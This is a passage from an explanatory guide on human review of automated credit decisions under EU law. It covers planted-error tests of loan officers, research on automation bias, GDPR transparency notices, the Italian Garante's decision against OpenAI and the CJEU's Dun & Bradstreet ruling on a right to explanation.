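The most direct test is to slip files with known mistakes into the officers' normal queue and count how many they catch. The EDPS calls these "red team" anomaly injections. It recommends running them regularly and recording how accurately and how fast the reviewers respond, as long as the tests don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. A planted file must therefore never trigger a real letter or a query to the credit agency.

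Suppose the lender plants 60 such files over three months. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them takes the officers four hours a month. The officers catch 24 of the 60, or 40%.

A sample of only 60 files gives a rough estimate. The standard error of a share p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or about 6.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 40% catch rate, from about 28% to 52%. The officers therefore probably catch about 60 of the 150 real errors a month, with a 95% interval of about 41 to 79.

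Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many files. The lender should also be cautious about treating a higher catch rate as a real improvement. If the officers catch 33 of 60 in the next quarter, the rate has risen by 15 points, but the interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 33. The test gives almost no information about a single officer. One who catches 5 of her 12 planted files could have a true rate between about 19% and 68%, so the lender can use the results to judge the team but not to rank its members.

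The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of which errors to plant can distort the result much more. Suppose 30 of the planted files contained a debt that the applicant had already repaid, and the officers caught 20 of them. The other 30 resembled the case of the nurse who came back from abroad, and the officers caught only 4. If 100 of the 150 real errors each month are like the nurse's, the officers catch about 47, or 31%, rather than the 40% measured in the test. The lender should report the two kinds separately because they need different remedies.

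### Taking the score away

Planted errors show how many mistakes the officers miss but not why they miss them, so the EDPS checklist also includes periodic tests of how people decide without the system's support.

The lender could take 80 old applications, 40 of which the model wrongly refused, and give each one to two officers, only one of whom sees the score. Each officer sees the score for half her files, so that an unusually strict officer doesn't distort the comparison. Suppose the officers approve 26 of the 40 wrongly refused applicants without the score but only 16 with it. The score is then probably leading them away from the right answer, and hiding it for longer should help. With so few files, the gap of 25 percentage points is uncertain by about 21 points either way.

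If the officers also approve only 16 of the 40 without the score, automation bias is not the main problem. They may lack training, or the files may lack the documents they need, and hiding the score won't fix either problem. The other 40 files, which the model rightly refused, test whether officers approve every loan when they work without the score.

### Sampling the logs

The third test uses real cases. The EDPS suggests analysing a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%, covering different kinds of outcome. The lender already plans to have a second officer judge every tenth refusal separately, which gives it a sample of 300 a month. The second officer may find faults that nobody thought to plant.

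However, a sample of 300 refusals contains only about 15 mistaken ones. If the first officers caught 6 of them, the detection rate is again 40%, but the confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%, and checking the sample takes 60 hours. Planted files measure detection with less work.

The sample is better for measuring wrongful overrides, because it contains about 285 correct refusals. Suppose the first officers reversed 6 of these, or 2.1%. At that rate they would make 60 wrongful overrides a month, which equals the number of errors they probably catch. The review would then cost €24,000 a month without reducing the number of wrong decisions. But the interval for 6 in 285 runs from about 1% to 4.5%, or from 28 to 129 wrongful overrides a month. The lender needs several months of samples before it can conclude that its review does more good than harm.

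The logs also record how long officers took and which documents they opened. The checklist includes measuring average reaction time and documenting how often reviewers agree. Both figures need careful interpretation. A high agreement rate is almost inevitable when nearly every answer is the same, since two officers who each refused 95% of cases at random would agree on 90.5% of them. A more useful measure is how often the second officer also wants to lend when the first does.

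### Where the tests mislead

Officers who recognise a planted file will take more care over it. Medical researchers face the same problem. In a trial with doctors in Pakistan, according to its registry entry on Veeva, researchers showed the cases in random order "to prevent detection patterns" and made the errors subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. The lender can model its planted errors on real ones and compare how long officers spend on planted files and on the others. If they spend 25 minutes on planted files and 11 on the rest, they can probably tell them apart.

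It is fair to tell officers that they are tested, but not when. Knowing about the tests will probably make them more attentive, which is partly the purpose, but the measured rate at which they catch errors may then hold only while the tests continue.

A harder problem is that the lender often doesn't know the right answer. It can ask the credit agency whether a debt is still open, but it can't know whether the nurse would have repaid a loan she never received. If a panel of experienced officers judges the case, the test measures agreement with the panel, including its prejudices. The lender could also lend to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the threshold, if a separate assessment shows they can afford the loan, and see who repays. This is the best evidence available, but it takes a year or more to collect.

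The GDPR also covers detection rates, timestamps and screen records from the tests if the lender can link them to an officer. The lender must inform the officers and have a legal ground for processing the data, which can rarely be consent in employment. National employment law may add conditions. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that monitor employees. Results for the whole team are usually enough to test the review process. If software automatically cut the bonus of any officer below a certain detection rate, the lender might be taking Article 22 decisions about its own staff.

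Planted files can raise the same issue. A copy of the nurse's application with a new name may still identify her by her career, so inventing applicants is safer.

Finally, a measure loses its value when it becomes a target. Officers who must reach an override rate of 5% can reverse refusals at random, like the third team in the table. Managers should look at detection and wrongful overrides together, and never set a quota for overrides.

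### Experiments with professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. One of the clearest measurements comes from the mammography experiment that the EDPS cites as a reason to let reviewers decide first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results. The 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms with only correct suggestions, so that they would come to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 (30%) were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than the lender's model, so the figures don't carry over directly to everyday work.

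The European Commission's study of hiring and lending staff, described earlier, comes closer to the lender's situation. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose 12 times which of two applicants to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

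About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had. Participants followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, so they earned no more than participants without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

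This distrust did not protect the applicants. Professionals who decided without AI favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women and Italians. Although participants disagreed with the AI almost half the time, its bias still influenced the results, which is a good reason not to treat a high override rate as proof of scrutiny. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

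Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed AI recommendations far more readily than in the Commission's experiment. They asked 528 people to choose three of five CVs for an interview, for jobs ranging from housekeeper to sales engineer. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had made the CVs similar in quality, so participants had little else to base their choice on, whereas the applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in education, income and interview score. This may explain part of the difference, and it suggests that reviewers are most easily led in close cases, where a lender most wants a second opinion.

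People also tend to accept advice that suits them. *'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several other studies of selective reliance, including work on public officials by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. An officer with a poor opinion of people who have lived abroad may therefore check the nurse's refusal less carefully, so the lender should look at detection rates for different groups of applicants as well as the average.

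Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no knowledge of the task and good reason to hurry. Where experts did something like their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Loan officers are experts, but one with 30 files a day and a target to meet also has reason to hurry.

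### Language models as advisers

Recent experiments have tested how people, mostly doctors, respond to advice written as fluent text. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial much like the planted-error test above. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

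Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. The training may have helped somewhat, which the trial couldn't test without an untrained group, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

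In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology made 736 decisions, first alone and then with an answer from a language model that cited its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of cases. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases.

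When physicians thought that none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so the researchers can't be sure the citations caused the change. The result is still relevant to the lender, because a language model might write one-page summaries for its officers. A reference to page 4 of a bank statement may make a sentence more convincing even when page 4 doesn't support it. The lender's planted errors should therefore include summaries that cite a real page but draw a wrong conclusion.

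AI advice can also do more harm than good even when reviewers rarely change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, where it matters whether the share is above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the other side of that threshold on the AI's advice. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

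### How often officials disagree in practice

Outside the laboratory, override rates are often the only evidence available. In the Polish job centres described earlier, advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the algorithm's classifications. Poland's constitutional court objected in 2018 that the rules on the data used lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government ended the scheme in 2019.

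According to press reports from 2021, prison staff in Catalonia departed from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, in about 3% of cases. In about 95% of cases, Spanish police officers kept the risk level that the VioGén system computed for victims of domestic violence. The interior ministry introduced a revised version of VioGén in 2025.

These figures put an upper limit on how many errors the officials caught but don't show how many they missed. If RisCanvi were wrong about 15% of prisoners, a 3% override rate would mean that officials caught at most a fifth of its errors. If it were wrong about 3%, they might have caught them all.

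Austria's employment service planned a system to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, with counsellors making the final decision. The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, before its nationwide launch, and a court overturned the ban. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back because the outcome depended on how far the system's score in fact determined what counsellors did. The plan to leave the final decision to counsellors could not show this, and there were no figures from routine use.

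Officials don't always follow the scores they are given. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examines American services for homeless people, where caseworkers are supposed to use a score in deciding who gets intensive help. The scores only weakly predicted the caseworkers' decisions, and didn't predict them at all for families and young people, so the caseworkers were plainly not rubber-stamping the scores. But the data record only who received help, so nobody can tell whether departing from the scores led to better decisions.

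*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial with real patients. A computer could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. The researchers see this as evidence that doctors didn't simply copy the chatbot. A planted error would provide stronger evidence, since the doctors and the chatbot may have reached the same conclusions.

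### Designs that help

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) has found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it, but this benefit is not guaranteed. In a randomised trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone. The lender should hide the score at first, as planned, and check whether this makes a difference to its own officers.

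The same research suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. "An open debt of €2,400 from 2019" is a useful explanation because an officer can check it in a minute, whereas "No recent credit history" gives her nothing to check. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

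Some evidence also supports the lender's plan to ask officers for the same short note whether they confirm or reverse a refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Warnings on individual cases look promising too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, had 72 trained doctors assess six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9). It's unclear from the trial which of the two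 cues helped. The lender could imitate the traffic light by building a second model from different data and marking refusals on which the two models disagree. Its officers might still learn to ignore warnings that are usually false. This risk is greater than in the trial, because only 5% of refusals are errors.

In the CV experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes. This effect is useful but small compared with the influence of the AI's recommendations.

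### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and, drawing on such evidence, argued that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies make matters worse by legitimising faulty and controversial algorithms. They also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm by pointing to the human reviewer.

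He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. A democratic body would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Green's criticism applies especially to the GDPR. A lender whose officers have real influence over decisions falls outside Article 22, so it has a strong incentive to employ reviewers but much less incentive to find out what they miss. Regulators' tests for meaningful review deal mainly with authority, competence and information. An officer can have all three and still catch only 40% of the errors, and no regulator has said whether that is enough.

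People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively, though. The pathologists in the lung trial adopted only a tenth of the AI's errors, and the dermatology physicians rejected wrong advice more often than they accepted it. Success seems to depend on the task, how the advice is presented and whether the reviewer can check it. Human review also has other purposes, such as giving applicants someone to argue with, which it can serve even when reviewers miss many errors.

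Green's proposal still allows human oversight but places the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to rely on it. The democratic vote has no obvious counterpart for a private lender, but the lender can still test its review before relying on it. It could choose a minimum detection rate, mix 240 invented files with planted errors into its officers' ordinary files, and keep the model out of use if the officers fall short. With 240 errors, a detection rate of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 46%. Reading the invented files would take 48 hours, or 8% of the time the officers spend on review in a month.

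## Telling people in advance how AI uses their data

The lender learns from its tests how many mistaken refusals its officers miss. Some of the wrongly refused applicants could point out the mistake themselves if they knew about the scoring. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR therefore require controllers to notify people without waiting for a request.

### What a notice contains and when it is due

Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, such as the answers on the lender's application form. The lender must give its name and contact details, and those of its data protection officer if it has one. It must state each purpose and its legal ground, and name the interest it pursues if it relies on legitimate interest. It must also tell applicants who receives their data, whether the data leaves the EU, how long the lender keeps it, and what happens if they refuse to supply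 it. The lender must list their rights, including the right to complain to a supervisory authority. For Article 22 decisions, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the decision's significance and likely consequences for the applicant.

For data from other sources, such as the credit agency's file, Article 14 also requires the lender to name the categories of data and where they come from.

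The lender must give applicants the Article 13 information when it collects their data, so they need to see the notice before they fill in the form. For the agency's data, the lender has at most a month to inform them, and less if it contacts the applicant or passes the data on sooner. Since the lender answers most applications within days, one notice at the start covering both sources is simplest. If the lender later wants to use the data for a new purpose, such as training a model on old applications, it must inform the applicants before it begins.

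Article 13 covers data collected directly from people, and its only exemption is for information they already have. Article 14 covers data obtained from other sources. It also exempts a controller if informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, if a law expressly provides for obtaining the data, or if professional secrecy forbids disclosure. A lender that collects data from its applicants therefore can't argue that informing them is too much work.

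### Explaining the logic before there is a decision

In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party interpreted the "logic involved" as the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it, and did not ask controllers to publish the full algorithm. In its example, a lender that uses credit scores tells applicants the main characteristics it considers, where the data come from and why they matter. The lender also tells them that it regularly tests the scoring for fairness, and whom to contact if they want a refusal reconsidered.

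A list of factors alone helps applicants very little, so the lender should also say whether each important factor raises or lowers the score. The nurse in the example learned only after the refusal that a short credit history lowers the score. If she had known before applying, she could have attached her foreign bank statements to the application.

The Working Party wanted the consequences explained with real, tangible examples. An insurer that monitors driving could show how much more a driver with dangerous habits would pay. A lender can explain what happens to an application with a low score.

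This duty applies even to a lender whose officers examine every refusal, because its automatic approvals are also Article 22 decisions. The same model scores everyone, so the lender can give all applicants one general explanation of it. Applicants who want an account of their own result can ask for one separately.

### Describing the model when a person decides

If officers also examined the approvals, Article 13 would no longer expressly require the lender to explain the logic behind its decisions. But the article requires that explanation "at least" for Article 22 decisions, and under recital 60, controllers should tell people about profiling and its consequences whether or not a human makes the decision. The Working Party called it good practice to explain the logic in these cases too.

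Consumer lenders have a firmer duty under the 2023 credit directive. When they refuse an application after an automated assessment, they must tell the consumer that the assessment was automated and that the consumer has a right to a human assessment. The AI Act will add a duty to inform people about high-risk systems once its postponed rules apply.

The lender should make clear in the notice how much influence the model has, by stating what it produces and what the officer can do in response. "A loan officer decides on your application" may be true, but applicants wouldn't learn from it that the officer also sees a score from the model. "We use AI to support our staff" is too vague, because it could also refer to a spelling checker.

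The organisation also has to keep the description accurate. If it promises that an officer reads every file and its logs show otherwise, the notice becomes evidence against it.

### A notice for the lender

In separate guidelines on transparency, which it revised in 2018, the Working Party recommended layered notices. The first layer should contain the controller's identity, the purposes, the person's rights, and whatever would affect or surprise people most. The full information should be one click away, in a single place. A first layer for the lender, shown above the application form, could read:

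> **How we decide on your loan**
>
> Example Credit uses a computer model to assess your application. It gives you a score from 0 to 100 for how likely you are to repay.
>
> The model uses your income and expenses, which we take from your form and bank statements. It also uses your debts and past repayments, which we get from the credit agency Example Score. Missed payments and high debts lower your score most. A short credit history also lowers it, even if you have always paid on time. If you have lived abroad, please send us your foreign bank statements.
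>
> If you score 40 or more, the computer approves your loan without a person checking it. If you score less, a loan officer reads your application and decides. The officer sees your score but can overrule it.
>
> If we refuse, we will give you our main reasons. Whatever the decision, you can tell us why you disagree and ask an officer to look at it again. Use this link or call us.
>
> We also use past applications to train the model. **You can object to this**, and objecting will not affect your application.
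>
> Read more about your rights, our legal grounds, who receives your data, how long we keep them, and how to complain to the data protection authority.

This notice takes about a minute to read. The right to object has its own paragraph because Article 21 requires controllers to present it clearly and separately from other information. The GDPR doesn't require the lender to publish the threshold of 40, so a lender that changes it often could write "a low score" instead.

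The second layer would contain the remaining information that Articles 13 and 14 require. It should state the legal basis for each purpose, for example contract for assessing the application and legitimate interest for training the model.

The following notice for the same lender has a fault in every line.

| Defective notice | Fault |
|---|---|
| "We use advanced technology to give you the best service." | Hides the scoring, its logic and the possibility of a refusal |
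| "Our qualified staff make all lending decisions." | False for the 7,000 automatic approvals, and silent about the score that officers see |
| "We may use your data to improve our services." | Does not reveal that the lender trains a model, and "may" leaves open whether it does |
| "We receive data from trusted partners." | Names neither the credit agency nor the kinds of data |
| "We rely on consent, contract or legitimate interest." | Does not match grounds with purposes, so applicants can't tell whether they may withdraw consent or object |
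| "We keep your data for as long as necessary." | Gives no period and no way of working one out |
| "You have all rights under applicable law." | Lists no rights, no contact and no authority to complain to |
| The link appears only after the applicant has sent the form | Comes too late |
| The notice is in English, while the form is in the applicants' own language | Many applicants can't read it |

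### Whether people read notices

Article 12 requires notices to be concise, but Articles 13 and 14 require more than a dozen pieces of information. If a lender includes them all in one text, most people won't read to the end. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, 13% of internet users in the EU said they read privacy statements in full, 47% in part and 37% not at all. Of those who didn't read everything, two-thirds blamed the length.

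People probably read privacy policies even less than they admit. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join an invented social network. Three-quarters skipped its privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. Almost all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

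Shortening a privacy policy doesn't ensure that people understand it. Aleecia McDonald and colleagues tested how well 749 internet users understood six companies' policies in different formats. Participants did not reliably understand the policies in any format. They found answers faster in layered policies than in ordinary ones but made more mistakes, probably because they didn't open the full policy when the short version lacked the answer. They also didn't answer better when policies had better readability scores.

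The lender should therefore assume that many applicants see only the first layer and that some don't see even that. Any information that could change what an applicant does, such as the advice to send foreign bank statements, should be in the first layer. The refusal letter should repeat how to ask for a review, because all 3,000 refused applicants have a reason to read the letter. The Working Party also suggested testing notices on users. The lender could show its draft to 50 people and ask whether a computer can approve their loan and what lowers their score.

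The complete second layer is still worth writing. Few applicants will read it, but consumer organisations, journalists and regulators will, and they can complain on behalf of people who never opened it.

### Data from elsewhere for training

A company that trains a model on people's records often has no contact with those people. Suppose the lender buys 200,000 old loan files from another bank. At an assumed €1 per letter, informing everyone would cost €200,000, which the lender might call disproportionate. But if the other bank already sends these customers a yearly statement, it could include the lender's notice at almost no extra cost.

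Under recital 62, whether informing people would take disproportionate effort depends on factors including how many people are involved, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place. The Working Party wanted controllers to weigh that effort against the effects on people who are not informed. It also warned against routine use of the disproportionate effort exemption for purposes other than archiving, research and statistics.

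The question is most pressing for generative AI, whose developers collect text and images from the internet with automated tools. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and Hunton reports that the public could comment until 30 October. In the draft, the EDPB acknowledges that people often don't know about scraping. It accepts that a developer may not have to inform them individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which depends on how the developer designs the processing. A developer that removes names and addresses early may have no practical way to contact people, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not oblige it to collect contact details just to do so.

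The draft covers private organisations that scrape data, commission others to scrape it, or reuse a scraped dataset. It does not cover an organisation's own data, so the lender can't rely on it to avoid telling applicants that it trains AI on their files.

Under Article 14, a developer that relies on the exemption must still protect people's rights and interests, including by making the information public. The French CNIL has accepted that a developer with very many sources may describe them by category or name only the main ones. The EDPB lists measures that can help a developer rely on legitimate interest to justify scraping, such as extra transparency and easier ways for people to exercise their rights. A page on the developer's website is the minimum, but people who have never used its product have no reason to visit it.

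### The Italian decision against OpenAI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, provisionally restricted the company's processing of data about people in Italy in March 2023. It lifted the restriction in April, subject to nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training for users and non-users, give both groups a tool for objecting, and let people have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, deleted. It also had to agree with the authority on a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data.

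On 15 May 2023, OpenAI ran newspaper advertisements and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica*. The authority objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it beforehand, and later judged the company's further plans for newspapers and television unlikely to reach the intended public.

The decision of November 2024 found several faults in the privacy policy OpenAI had in March 2023. The policy existed only in English, even for minors. The registration process linked to it too late for people to read it before entering their data. The policy gave neither users nor non-users any information about the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models.

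OpenAI replied that its privacy policy mentioned improving and developing its services, and that a pop-up warned users that trainers might review their conversations. The authority answered that nobody would connect the ordinary phrase "improving services" with training a generative model. It also said that pop-ups and help pages could add to a privacy policy but not replace it.

In its defence on informing non-users, OpenAI pointed to the research papers, technical documents and posts it had published since 2019. Garante Privacy saw no reason why non-users would have looked for them. It found the defence hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT's success was unexpected, because an average person was unlikely to follow the publications of a specialised research company. OpenAI admitted that non-users could not object at first, and that it introduced a way to do so only after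 the authority stepped in.

The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month media campaign. The fine also covered four other infringements, including the failure to identify a legal ground before processing data for training and the lack of age checks, so it doesn't show how large a fine for a defective notice alone would be.

On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision imposing the fine because the Italian authority had lost its competence. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian authority notified OpenAI of its charges. According to a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority if there is no final decision. The Italian authority argued that this applied only to continuing infringements and that OpenAI's were already complete.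 The court disagreed, partly because an authority would then have to decide whether an infringement was continuing or complete before anyone knew whether that authority was competent.

OpenAI had also contested the findings on transparency, but the Tribunale di Roma did not need to examine them, so they have no legal force, although no court has found them wrong. The decision is no longer on the authority's website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the judgment, argues that the reasoning on competence is unpersuasive and that there is a gap in enforcement when a company launches a product. A company could release a product without an office in the EU and open one once an investigation is under way. It would still have to answer to the new lead authority, which would take over the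 case.

The Italian findings remain useful to other controllers because most of them follow directly from the text of Articles 12 and 13. The lender's defective notice has three of the same faults: the late link, the wrong language and the vague phrase about improving services.

### The coordinated checks of 2026

Supervisory authorities also examine notices on their own initiative. Each year the EDPB chooses a subject for joint enforcement, and on 19 March 2026 it launched an action on Articles 12 to 14. The EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026) announced that 25 authorities would contact controllers in different sectors, either to investigate formally or to gather facts first. The authority in Brandenburg, for example, is concentrating on recruitment agencies, many of which receive CVs from someone other than the candidate and so also have duties under Article 14.

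The authorities planned to compare their findings in the second half of the year and then submit a joint report to the Board. The report on the 2025 action, which covered the right to erasure, came out in 2026, so the transparency results will probably appear in 2027. The lender shouldn't wait for them, because a fact-finding questionnaire can still lead to a formal investigation.

### The proposed exemption for simple relationships

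The Digital Omnibus would add a second exemption to Article 13. Recital 36 of the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft gives the example of a customer whose roof a craftsman is coming to repair. She already knows who he is and why he needs her address, so she would learn little from a written notice.

The conditions are narrow. The controller must have a direct and clearly limited relationship with the person, use little data in simple and foreseeable ways, and have good reason to believe that the person already knows who it is and why it wants the data. The processing must not be likely to pose a high risk. Sports clubs and associations could also benefit when they manage their members, but employers and public authorities could not. People would keep their right to ask for their data under Article 15.

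The Society for Computers & Law reports that the Council's October negotiating position would simplify information duties "in certain low-risk situations". This fits the May draft, though the exact conditions may have changed since. In March, EDRi had asked in *The Digital Omnibus* for the proposed changes to transparency duties to be deleted or strengthened. Its concern is easier to understand for information people don't already have. A customer knows her roofer's name, but not how long he keeps her data or which authority would handle a complaint.

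The lender could not use the exemption because it examines bank statements, buys data from an agency and must do an impact assessment, as its processing is likely to pose a high risk. The Commission's original proposal also expressly excluded controllers that take Article 22 decisions.

Small firms that use AI are the harder case. If the roofer puts his customers' emails into a chatbot to write his quotes, he still uses little data, but few customers would expect him to do this. Under the wording of the May recital, he would probably have to inform them, though one sentence at the bottom of his emails, pointing to a full notice on his website, might be enough. The recital explicitly allows this layering wherever the exemption does not apply.

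## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The lender's notice gives every applicant the same information about the model. A refused applicant will want to know what counted against her in particular. She can ask under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the part of the right of access that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for notices, so it was unclear whether a controller owes people anything more once it has made a decision.

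### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. In their view, it required companies to explain how a system works in general, which can be done in advance, but not why it decided a particular case as it did. A company gives notice under Article 13 before there is any decision to explain, and Article 15 uses the same wording. Recital 71 does mention an explanation, but this did not change their view.

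Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same journal that year. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for example to contest the decision under Article 22(3), and that a right to such information is a right to an explanation. They also doubted that explaining how a system works in general is so separate from explaining a particular decision, since someone who knows exactly how a model works and which data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result.

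*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars expected little from the right, even if it existed, because so many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. The Council of Europe's updated convention is broader, as it lets people ask for the reasoning behind data processing whenever someone applies the results to them, whether or not a human took part.

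In April 2023, before the CJEU had ruled on the issue, the Amsterdam court of appeal largely granted requests from Uber and Ola drivers for information about the companies' algorithms. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), expected these rulings to have major consequences for the disputed right to an explanation.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned the refused €10-a-month phone contract mentioned earlier. The customer, called CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency that ran the automated check, to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It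 had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the agency gave CK no new information. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to establish what the agency had to disclose. The expert concluded that it had to give CK at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said that the agency had to list the scores it had computed under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

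The Vienna court had good reason to want a check on the information the agency had sent CK. That information, which included a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. In 2022 the court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" requires. The CJEU decided SCHUFA first and answered on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which varies between the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch text asks for useful information and the Romanian for relevant information, while the German and English words can refer to both intelligibility and value. The court held that these meanings complement each other, so the information should have all these qualities. It then reasoned that the information is meant to help people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without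 understanding the reasons for it. The court therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result, much as Selbst and Powles had argued.

The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. Sending a formula or an algorithm isn't enough, because most people can't understand it. Describing every step isn't enough either, because that isn't concise. A statistician could have recalculated CK's score from the expert's list, but CK herself might have learned little from it. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.

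CK can check the data through the ordinary right to a copy, which covers the credit profile the agency produced. The agency also has to explain why that profile differed from the score it sent her. But the CJEU did not require the agency to give her a way to check that explanation. If she suspects the explanation is false, she will usually need an authority or a court to investigate.

### Trade secrets

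Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state can't decide in advance the outcome of balancing the interests in an individual case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under Recital 63, protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

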